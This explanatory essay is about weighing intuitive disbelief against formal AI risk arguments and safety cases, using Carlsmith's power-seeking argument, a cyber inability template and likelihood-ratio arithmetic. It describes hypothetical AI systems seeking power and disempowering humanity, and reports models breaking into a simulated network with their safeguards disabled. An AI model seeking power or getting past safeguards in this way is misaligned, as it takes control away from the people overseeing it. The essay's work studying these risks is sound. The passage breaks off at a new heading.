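# How to handle disagreement with formal AI risk arguments when intuition conflicts with the model

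## Risk arguments, safety cases and intuitive dissent

Formal arguments about AI risk go step by step from stated premises to a conclusion about danger or safety. The conclusion of a risk argument is how likely a harm is, often calculated by putting a probability on each step. A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Both are meant to help people decide whether to build and release powerful AI systems.

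Readers of either kind can accept every step of an argument, or at least find nothing wrong with it, and still not believe the conclusion. Intuitive dissent is disbelief in an argument's conclusion by someone who cannot yet say which step is wrong. The dissenter may be a member of the public, a reviewer checking a company's safety case, or the person who wrote the argument. Simply accepting the conclusion is a bad response because it discards anything the dissenter knows but cannot put into words. Dismissing the argument is also bad, because anyone can disbelieve anything, and arguing would be pointless if disbelief were enough to reject a conclusion.

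### A risk argument: power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good example of a risk argument because Carlsmith wrote out every premise and gave each a probability. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand with reasonable accuracy how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

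| Premise (by 2070) | Credence in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
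| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so Carlsmith could multiply them. He rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

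A reader can find every figure in this table reasonable and still think the result absurd. She should first check that she disagrees with it. Someone who says "I don't believe AI will disempower humanity" may still agree with Carlsmith, who in 2021 thought it about 95% likely that no catastrophe of this kind would happen by 2070. The reader disagrees with him only if her own figure is far from his, so she needs at least a rough figure.

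The formal argument also depends on judgment. Multiplying the six probabilities is mechanical, but Carlsmith chose each one by judgment, as he openly acknowledged. He left a 20% chance that premise 2 is false, partly because he distrusted his own sense that certain tasks obviously need a planning agent. On premise 5, he reasoned that $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone. He reported that his overall estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. A dissenter's intuition is therefore the same general sort of judgment, applied to the conclusion instead of the premises.

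### A safety case: the cyber inability argument

Britain's nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers who follow the practice keep a case up to date from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning. AI researchers later borrowed the method, and their simplest version is the inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the developer arguing that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

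Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote an inability argument for cyberattacks that developers could fill in with their own test results. Its top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support it:

- The system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards removed.
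- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The top claim follows if both sub-claims hold and together cover every kind of attack. A reviewer can find no flaw in the test results and still suspect that a clever attacker would get something useful out of the system. Goemans and colleagues warned that some claims in the template could turn out false and undermine the conclusion. They also accepted that developers may be unable to foresee novel attacks, and proposed monitoring for them after release.

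These claims contain no probabilities. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for acceptable risk because, in their view, nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. The person who must approve the release therefore gets a yes-or-no statement without knowing how far to trust it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by treating confidence in the top claim as a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A dissenter and an author then differ over how probable the conclusion is, as they do with Carlsmith's argument.

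### The basic probability terms

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny, and whose record shows that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty. A listener who knows the record and expects it to hold should have a credence of 95% that tomorrow will be sunny. The 95% measures how far to trust the forecast, which the forecaster gave without a probability.

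Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, would be "scary smart". She put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it was scary smart and 10% if it was not. Her overall estimate before the release should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If a friend had asked how worried she was, she might have said 10%, because the frightening model was far off and hard to picture. She would then feel that a formal estimate of 42% was far too high, even though it followed from her own beliefs.

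Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so Carlsmith's 2022 revision more than doubled his odds of catastrophe.

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a smoke alarm goes off in 90% of kitchen fires and on 3% of evenings without one, its sound has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of fire. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If a fire breaks out on one evening in a thousand, odds of 1 to 999 become 30 to 999, or a probability of about 3%, so there is probably no fire even though the alarm is good evidence of one. Similarly, the value of an intuition that an argument has gone wrong depends heavily on how often that intuition arises when the argument is sound.

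### Four things called intuition

That false-alarm rate cannot be the same for every intuition, because people use the word for at least four different things.

Intuition is most credible when it comes from trained pattern recognition. Someone who has worked in a field for years often senses that a statement is wrong well before she can prove it. A commenter on *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, described a mathematician's intuition as many years of experience with similar problems, operating in the back of the head, and pointed out that there is little such experience with advanced AI. Some areas offer more of it than others. A penetration tester, who breaks into companies' networks at their request to find the weak points, learns within days whether an attack worked, so her unease about a cyber safety case deserves attention. She has no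 comparable training for judging premise 5 of Carlsmith's argument, because nobody has yet watched a society lose control to machines.

Much disbelief in AI catastrophe comes from a general prior that the world changes slowly and that people cope. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledged that this prior has some support. Governments banned asbestos and leaded fuel, engineers made flying safe, and the overpopulation disaster that many people expected in the 1970s did not arrive. Nielsen, a physicist by background, had hoped for decades that worries about AI would go the same way. He changed his mind because he doubted that safeguards could keep up with such a large increase in human power.

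The prior is respectable evidence because it summarises a real record, but it also depends on which record the analyst chooses. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no such set of past cases exists for an AI catastrophe, and that in practice analysts choose the comparison by intuition. Treating AI as another new technology gives a comforting answer, while treating it as the arrival of a more capable species, as people do when they compare humanity's future position with that of chimpanzees today, gives an alarming one.

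Emotional reactions, or the lack of them, are a poorer guide. Carlsmith worked on AI risk for years without feeling afraid of it. He could picture the burnt cities of a nuclear war, but when he thought of AI he tried to picture tiny robots and mostly failed. At the time he took his calm as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. Later he gave it less weight, because such calm is common in people who are about to be proved wrong. Young men have gone cheerfully to war while agreeing that the trenches would be terrible. Most people do not feel that they will die, but that feeling is no evidence about how long they will live. Fear can also mislead. A man with a flying phobia who knows he will think a crash likely once he is on board has no reason to raise his estimate beforehand.

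Even so, a feeling can expose a mistake in the numbers, as it did for Carlsmith. His report put 65% on APS systems arriving by 2070 and 5% on catastrophe, which implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems arrive. His numbers therefore committed him to being about 92% confident that things would turn out all right if such systems arrived. When he imagined that moment, he expected to be much more frightened than those odds implied, and he concluded that 5% was too low. His fear mattered here because he could turn it into a question about a particular conditional probability.

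Finally, distrust of long arguments is a reaction to the form of the reasoning and has little to do with AI. Carlsmith felt this distrust too. He wrote in 2021 that his own scenario felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of the future of this type generally turn out wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He reacted similarly to the argument that people live in a computer simulation, which he took seriously on reflection but otherwise felt was "fake somehow". The distrust has a sound basis, because errors can build up along a chain of premises. But it counts against good long arguments as well as bad ones, and better evidence for any single premise does nothing to relieve it.

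Risk arguments about very capable AI also look unconvincing because they lack detail, and they would lack it whether or not the danger was real. Nielsen observed that a fully detailed path to extinction would be dangerous to publish, and that any path a human can describe in detail does not require superhuman intelligence. Missing detail should therefore count less heavily against these arguments than it would against a bridge design.

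People usually experience these four as a single feeling that the conclusion must be wrong. A dissenter can begin to separate them by imagining a similar argument about another subject. If she would be just as suspicious of a six-premise argument about trade policy, part of her doubt is distrust of long arguments. If the feeling fades once she stops picturing robots, it was mostly emotional.

### Dissent in both directions

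The usual complaint against a risk argument is that it is too alarming. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and Carlsmith reports that Thorstad later thought even this too high. But he identifies the premise he rejects, so other philosophers can answer his objection in a way they could not answer a bare intuition. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including power, because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in the strong form that the argument from power-seeking needs.

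Risk arguments can also seem too mild, as Carlsmith's own did to him. Opinions about the risk vary widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters chosen for their accurate record on short-range forecasting questions, gave 0.12%. An estimate of 5% would have seemed too low to the concerned group and far too high to the sceptics.

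The intuitive objection to a safety case is that it is too reassuring, and recent events show that this objection can be correct. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into its hardest simulated network on every completed run without human help. The network, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. A developer could hardly make an inability case for either Astra model, arguing that it would not help attackers even with its safeguards removed, and would have to rely on the safeguards instead. A reviewer who felt uneasy about an inability case for such a model would have been right to doubt it, whether or not she had good reasons.

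Comparing risk arguments with safety cases helps test whether someone applies their intuitions consistently. The prior that things change slowly counts against Carlsmith's conclusion and in favour of the developer's. Distrust of long arguments counts against both, since Carlsmith's argument has six steps and a full safety case has far more. Someone who cites this distrust against the risk argument but then signs off the safety case is relying on some other reason, and should work out what it is.

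Intuition influences people on both sides of the AI risk debate. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, expected his own system to turn out benevolent, while Luke Muehlhauser worked for the Singularity Institute, a group that feared the opposite. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that intuition was the "puppet-master" of reason, and that people on both sides held very strong intuitions but could argue only for much weaker claims. Nielsen found much the same a decade later. He saw few people abandon their first intuition about AI risk, and those who did changed their minds because their friends thought differently. He charitably considered this an often sensible response to weak evidence. But because people rely on intuition in this way, two people who compare only their conclusions will probably not resolve their disagreement.

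### The order of work

Intuitive dissent is easier to handle in a fixed order. The dissenter first asks how much a feeling of this kind should change a probability. Next, she tries to find the premise, stated or unstated, that the feeling is about. She then checks the numbers, since some dissent disappears once the probabilities are consistent and some turns out to be about the probabilities themselves. Finally, she states any remaining objection as a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference, so that the argument's author can respond to it.

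Judging the source of the intuition should come only after the earlier steps. The 2012 LessWrong post suggests asking what mental process probably produced the intuition, how many people share it, and how accurate each person's past intuitions have been. These are good questions, but people who ask them first tend to stop there and dismiss an objection because of who made it. The last step is to decide. A release date or a vote will often come before anyone has explained the doubt, and the person responsible then has to decide anyway.

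## How much an intuition should shift a probability

Disagreement with an argument is evidence against its conclusion only if the disagreement would be less likely if the conclusion were true than if it were false. If a critic would have objected just as readily to a correct argument, her objection is no reason to change the estimate, however strongly she feels. As with a smoke alarm, the strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that she would object if the conclusion were false divided by the probability that she would object if it were true.

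### Testing a single critic

Suppose a risk argument has led an official to assign a 20% probability to AI causing a particular catastrophe. A critic reads the argument, cannot fault any step and still disbelieves it. To decide how much to adjust that probability, the official has to estimate how likely the critic was to react this way if the catastrophe will not happen, and how likely if it will.

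Suppose a critic would dissent with probability 0.6 if the risk is unreal and 0.4 if it is real. Her dissent is then 1.5 times as likely if the risk is unreal. A 20% credence that the risk is real is odds of 1 to 4. Dividing by 1.5 gives odds of 1 to 6, so the credence falls to about 14%. A more discerning critic might dissent with probability 0.6 if the risk is unreal but only 0.1 if it is real. Her dissent is 6 times as likely if the risk is unreal, which takes the odds to 1 to 24 and the credence to 4%. If both probabilities are 0.6, the credence stays at 20%.

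| Chance she dissents if the risk is unreal | Chance she dissents if the risk is real | Risk after she dissents | Risk after she accepts the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 14% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 20% |

The official can use the last column to check his ratio. If he would drop to 4% when the discerning critic objects, he must also rise to 36% when she accepts the argument, because she accepts it 90% of the time if the risk is real and only 40% if it is not. If her agreement would not have changed his estimate, he does not believe the ratio is 6 to 1 and should use one closer to 1 to 1.

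A ratio of 6 to 1 would be hard for anyone to achieve. The critic cannot see the future, so she can be more likely to object when a catastrophe is coming only if she is responding to something in the present that affects its likelihood. A penetration tester who feels uneasy about a cyber safety case may well be responding to something of that kind. Someone who distrusts every long argument would object either way, so her ratio is close to 1. How often a critic objects matters less than people tend to think. Chances of 0.06 and 0.01 give the same 6 to 1 ratio as 0.6 and 0.1, so an objection from someone who objects often can be as informative as one from someone who rarely does. The best basis for estimating the two chances is a record of the critic's past judgments on similar questions, and few people have one for AI catastrophe. Without a record, a ratio between 1 and 2 is much easier to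 defend than 6.

The belief that the world changes slowly is a view about how common catastrophes are, so it belongs in the official's starting figure. If he has already used it to reach 20%, and then lowers the figure again because a critic cites it, he has counted it twice. A reader can easily make the same mistake on her own, by letting her unease lower her estimate from 30% to 20% and then treating that unease as a new reason to go lower.

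### Critics who share a source

Five critics, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5:1, are much more persuasive than one if they are independent. Their ratios multiply to about 7.6, which lowers the odds from 1:4 to about 1:30 and the risk from 20% to about 3%.

Critics are independent here if, once we know whether the risk is real, one critic's reaction doesn't help us predict another's. Five colleagues who took their doubts from the same essay are not independent at all, because if the essay's author dissents, all five dissent. The chance of hearing five objections is then the same as for one critic, 0.6 if the risk is unreal and 0.4 if it is real, so the risk falls only to 14%.

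Most groups are in between. Suppose that once the first colleague has objected, each of the others would object with probability 0.85 if the risk is real and 0.9 if it isn't, because they mostly follow her but think a little for themselves. Each of their objections then multiplies the odds against the risk by only about 1.06. All five objections together lower the estimated risk to about 12%, far closer to the result for one critic than for five independent ones. People who have never met can still share a source, such as the same training, employer or story about failed predictions of doom.

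The official also needs to know how many people were asked. If ten people judged the argument independently and five objected, the five who accepted it count for the risk as strongly as the objectors count against it, at these ratios, and the figure returns to 20%. A list of dissenters therefore means little without the number of equally qualified readers who did not object. The same reasoning applies to alarm, so five people who became worried after reading the same book provide one person's worth of evidence that the worry is justified.

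### The chance that the argument is flawed

A critic's unease often concerns the argument more than the catastrophe: she suspects a mistake somewhere. The standard way to allow for this comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They pointed out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. For a disaster X, the figure a decision-maker needs is

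P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". The expert supplies only P(X | sound). Someone else must judge how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely the disaster would be in that case. No argument can fully supply these itself, since any allowance an author makes for his own errors might also contain an error.

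Suppose a safety case puts the chance of serious harm at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the case is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of harm is one in a thousand. The possibility that the case is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, eleven times the original figure, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the possible flaw. Further work on the one-in-a-million estimate would therefore hardly change the total.

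A 1% allowance for error seems modest for a long safety case about a new technology, given the error rates that Ord and colleagues collected, though these are only indirect evidence. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. According to one statistical model, the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that would undercount flawed papers, since many are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of administrations, even though they have every reason to be careful.

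A closer parallel is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Before it opened, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The calculation needed around 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival, but observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same thing even if such disasters were common. The corrected argument still gave a tiny risk. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the system dangerous, so P(X | flawed) can be small, but it does mean that the original estimate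 was much less reliable than it seemed.

Very small probabilities deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. At that size the first half of the formula is negligible, and almost all the risk comes from the chance that the physics, the model or the arithmetic is wrong. A model failed in this way in 1954, when the Castle Bravo nuclear test exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers at Los Alamos understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy.

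#### Why doubt raises low estimates more than it lowers high ones

A risk argument might put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. If a reader thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 1% if it is flawed, her estimate should be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1%, or 10.5%, which is still more than half the original figure.

Doubt multiplied the safety case's figure by eleven but cut the risk argument's by less than half. The result can never be lower than P(X | sound) × P(sound), so halving trust in an argument can at most halve its probability. But doubt can raise a small probability much more, because the other term, P(X | flawed) × P(flawed), can be thousands of times larger than the argument's original figure. To bring the 20% down to 2%, the reader would have to be about 95% sure that the argument is flawed, which is a strong claim when she has found no mistake in it.

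Ord and colleagues noted that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates, so it doesn't favour pessimism as such. Suppose someone argues that catastrophe is 99% certain. A reader who sees a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 1% if it is, ends up at about 89%. Her estimate of humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 1% to about 11%. Doubt about an argument moves any extreme figure towards what the reader would believe without it, and safety cases happen to make the most extreme claims.

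In absolute terms, however, the reviewer added ten in a million to the probability in the safety case, while the reader took nearly ten percentage points off the probability in the risk argument. Whether ten in a million matters depends on the stakes. It can be ignored for a house fire but not for an event that would kill a billion people, where it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths.

People disagree most about the fallback figure, P(X | flawed). From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the assumption, which it finds on all sides, that an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1% or 5% chance because smaller disasters have happened. This is a fair complaint about the 1% in the reader's calculation. But replacing it with 0.01% changes her answer only from 10.5% to 10.005%, because nearly all of that probability comes from the half of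 her credence she gives to the argument being sound. The fallback is crucial in the safety case, where raising the chance of harm from a flawed case from one in a thousand to one in ten raises the total from eleven in a million to about one in a thousand. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer what would happen if the case were wrong, and whether anything else would prevent the harm.

#### Where the critic comes in

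A reviewer's unease is evidence about P(flawed), not a new probability of harm, and the official can weigh it with the likelihood-ratio test. Suppose she feels uneasy about half of all flawed safety cases and a tenth of sound ones. Her unease then has a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1, so a 1% chance of a flaw becomes almost 5%, and the total risk rises from 11 to about 49 in a million. If a reader with the same 5 to 1 record felt uneasy about the half-trusted risk argument, trust in it would fall from 50% to 17%, and the risk estimate would fall from 10.5% to about 4%. An intuition can therefore change a risk estimate substantially, provided that it really does distinguish sound arguments from flawed ones. The official should make either this adjustment or the direct one to the odds of catastrophe, because making both would count the same feeling twice.

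The developer can address this kind of unease without knowing its cause by adding a safety argument that does not depend on the first. Physicists did this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would decay almost at once. If that was wrong, stable black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If that argument failed too, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. If a second argument for the AI system's safety also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The total risk falls back to about 1.1 in a million. Two arguments based on the same test results would not lower the risk this far, because they would not be independent.

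### Moore's move

A dissenter who is sure the conclusion is false may feel that this arithmetic concedes too much, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. This reply is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who used it against sceptics who denied that anyone can know an external world exists. He was more certain that he had a hand than of any of their premises, so he concluded that one of the premises was wrong without having to say which.

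Gwern's *One Man's Modus Ponens* compares a proof to plumbing, which can carry water but cannot create it. If a valid argument reaches a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. The argument alone cannot settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. That depends on which was more believable to begin with.

The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as likely as all its premises being true together. A reader who gives Carlsmith's catastrophe a 0.1% chance must therefore give his six premises at most a 0.1% chance of all being true, about one-fiftieth of his own estimate. She is entitled to that view, but it is a very large disagreement with him, and she has not yet identified which premises she disagrees with him about.

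Gwern quotes a distinction by the writer Gary Drescher that explains why Moore's move feels unsatisfying. Countering an argument means offering another argument for the opposite conclusion, while invalidating it means showing which step fails. Moore's move only counters, so it leaves two lines of reasoning in conflict, and the other person can reply by repeating hers. The same collection includes a case where countering was enough to locate the problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit assumed that the chance of a universe suited to life arising by accident was below one in a billion billion, and reasoned that even atheists must think God more likely than that. William Flesch replied that a mistake in the cosmology is also far more likely than one in a billion billion. His reply combines Moore's move with the flawed-argument formula, and it works because the number it attacks is so extreme, which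 Carlsmith's 5% is not.

Moore also had an unusually good starting point, since he was looking at his hand, whereas confidence that AI will not cause a catastrophe is a forecast. Rinard's *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* gives examples of strong convictions that people should abandon when they meet an abstract principle. It seems obvious that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, but each whole number can be paired with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on) with nothing left over, and two collections that match up in this way are the same size. Someone who applied Moore's move here would reject that principle and be wrong. Similarly, a gambler may feel after every run of heads that tails is due. Once he understands that each toss of a fair coin is equally likely to land either way, he should give up these judgments, even though he has dozens of them and only one principle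 against them.

Rinard uses this second example to answer the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who had argued that many judgments about particular cases should outweigh one general principle. She replies that all the judgments may come from a single confusion. The gambler's intuitions are no more independent than the opinions of five colleagues who read the same essay. Moore's move has some force if a dissenter has thought about why each premise seemed plausible and still finds the conclusion less believable than the premises, but almost none if she makes it before reading the premises closely.

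### Epistemic learned helplessness

Some people refuse to weigh an argument against an intuition at all. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another, so at least some of the theories had to be false. He concluded that he could not judge arguments in that field and should accept what professional archaeologists believe.

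He justifies this by applying the likelihood-ratio test to the argument itself. If false arguments in a field sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then finding one convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his earlier view. A reader who knows nothing about machine learning may well find false arguments about AI catastrophe as convincing as true ones. The same may be true of a company's safety case, which she is no better able to judge.

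The policy doesn't justify lowering an estimate, though its users sometimes suppose it does. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate where it was, so a reader who thought the risk was 3% before opening Carlsmith's report should still think so afterwards. The policy also stops applying as she learns more about the subject. An engineer who can test some of the premises has other evidence besides how persuasive they sound. Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most areas and reserves the policy for notoriously deceptive arguments on subjects he knows little about. He admits it has a drawback, because people who follow arguments wherever they lead, though more likely to end up as cranks or terrorists, are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

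A law student commenting on the essay gave a good example of intuitive dissent. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, a policy for which educated people at the time had many persuasive arguments. Only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student thought Butler had been wrong about everything else, and wondered whether he had been lucky or whether his Catholicism explained the vote. That is a fair question about any celebrated dissenter, because one correct objection is compatible with a ratio of 6 to 1 or 1 to 1. If religion explains the vote, other Catholics who objected would have been drawing on the same source.

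### Sequence and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a less drastic policy in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking relies on a single model of the form "A, and B, and C, therefore X", as Carlsmith's argument does. Cluster thinking consults several models, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar claims, and limits how much any one of them can influence the decision. The limit depends on the model's robustness, roughly the chance that its conclusion would stay the same after more information and better thinking. If an argument that isn't robust implies that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another, Karnofsky gives it no more weight than if it had implied that the cause was ten times as important.

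Karnofsky's main reason is that a long chain of reasoning can fail because of one bad step. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions on which the case for having one's body frozen after death depends, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If the right probability for one of them were 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked an eleventh condition that unlikely, his result would be far too high. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who thinks of a clever argument for jumping from a height. She should distrust it however large the supposed benefit, because any correction she makes will come from the same impaired mind.

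This way of thinking explains why someone might tell an author, "I see no problem with your reasoning", and then give it little weight. She may be drawing on dozens of half-remembered patterns. Karnofsky has noticed that such people, when asked for a reason, often give a single, fairly weak one because they cannot list all the patterns. Refuting that reason therefore does not refute their dissent. The author would do better to make the argument more robust, by finding better evidence for a probability both sides already accept as a best guess, or by reaching the same conclusion from a different model.

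Dissenters who cite cluster thinking tend to miss that it is a method for choosing actions and does not imply that a speculative probability is low. An official can limit how much Carlsmith's argument affects a budget and still believe the risk is 5%. Dissenters also tend to miss that Karnofsky thought most people stick to conventional views far too much and that the world needed more sequence thinking. He had once resisted the case for worrying about global catastrophic risks because it looked like a naive chain of logic, but changed his mind when he learned how much work had gone into it.

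The point about weak links applies at least as strongly to safety cases, because releasing an AI system safely is a plan, and an overlooked condition usually makes a plan less likely to work.

### Whether these replies excuse ignoring any argument

Moore's move, learned helplessness and cluster thinking all let someone keep her opinion without finding a mistake in the argument against it, so anyone can use them against any argument. Hegel complained that a person who appeals to common sense appeals to "an oracle within his breast" and has nothing to say to those who do not feel the same. Gwern gives the modern example of the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compared a believer's faith to the memory of an innocent defendant who knows he did not commit the crime, whatever the evidence suggests. The same reasoning would also protect belief in a literal six-day creation, which the philosopher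 Thomas Nagel thought Plantinga would have wanted to avoid.

The charge is correct about all three replies when people use them without limits. The likelihood-ratio test supplies the limit. The more reliably someone rejects unwelcome arguments, the weaker her dissent is as evidence, because her chance of dissenting from a true argument gets closer to her chance of dissenting from a false one. The innocent defendant's memory of being at home has a high ratio because he would be much less likely to have it if he had been at the scene. A dissenter who wants her intuition to have the same weight should be able to describe an argument that would have convinced her of an unwelcome conclusion.

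Critics sometimes compare AI risk to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by threatening an enormous harm that is almost certainly imaginary. If tiny probabilities of huge harms always counted, such threats could justify anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Someone who thinks they should be tiny needs an argument other than this comparison.

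### Whether the probabilities exist at all

The 20% in these examples was arbitrary, and some critics think any such figure for an unprecedented catastrophe is too. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warns that quantifying speculation makes it look more solid than it is. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would cover only today's technology, which is not what worries people. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts cannot even list all the catastrophes that might need a probability, and tend to imagine only ones that resemble the past.

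The LessWrong post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* makes the most precise version of the complaint. It calls a probability canonical if the available evidence would lead reasonable people with different theories to roughly the same figure. The chance of an asteroid strike is canonical, even for an asteroid larger than any on record, because everyone accepts the same laws of motion and each new observation narrows the estimate. For AI, people dispute the mechanism itself. A theory that AI ends in disaster and a theory that institutions keep it under control can both fit everything that has happened so far, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and each side keeps its initial belief. New evidence may even drive them further apart. If a model finds many unknown software flaws, one side can take this as evidence that AI makes attackers more dangerous,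 while the other takes it as evidence that AI improves defense.

A commenter objected that strong evidence is everywhere, because arguments about AI catastrophe involve algorithms, economics and politics, and present-day facts bear on all of these. The author replied that a large amount of evidence is useless if both theories predict it equally well. That is true, but the post assumes that they do. If two theories differ on whether developers can correct a misbehaving system, for instance, they should predict different results from attempts to do so today. The author implicitly concedes that the theories can make different predictions by proposing that both sides agree in advance on warning signs they would interpret in the same way.

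Others defend the numbers because people need them to make decisions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch without large statistical trials. Imprecise and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and an official who refuses to use them is still making a decision. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, defends probabilities for one-off events in general, including AI catastrophe and whether people will land on Mars before 2050. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts let people see over time who predicts AI progress accurately. This works well for forecasts about next year, but nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of extinction this way.

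If the critics are right to doubt that 20% means anything, their doubt applies equally to a dissenter's 0.1%, and to her confident feeling that nothing will happen. Her intuition also comes from experience of the world so far. If that experience fits both theories equally well, an intuition based on it cannot favour either one by 6 to 1.

The likelihood-ratio test does not require people to agree on a starting probability. Suppose two officials start at 1% and 50%, and both decide that a critic's dissent counts as 1.5 to 1 evidence against the risk. One moves to about 0.7% and the other to 40%. They are still far apart, mainly because they started with different probabilities.

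## Finding the disputed step with an argument map

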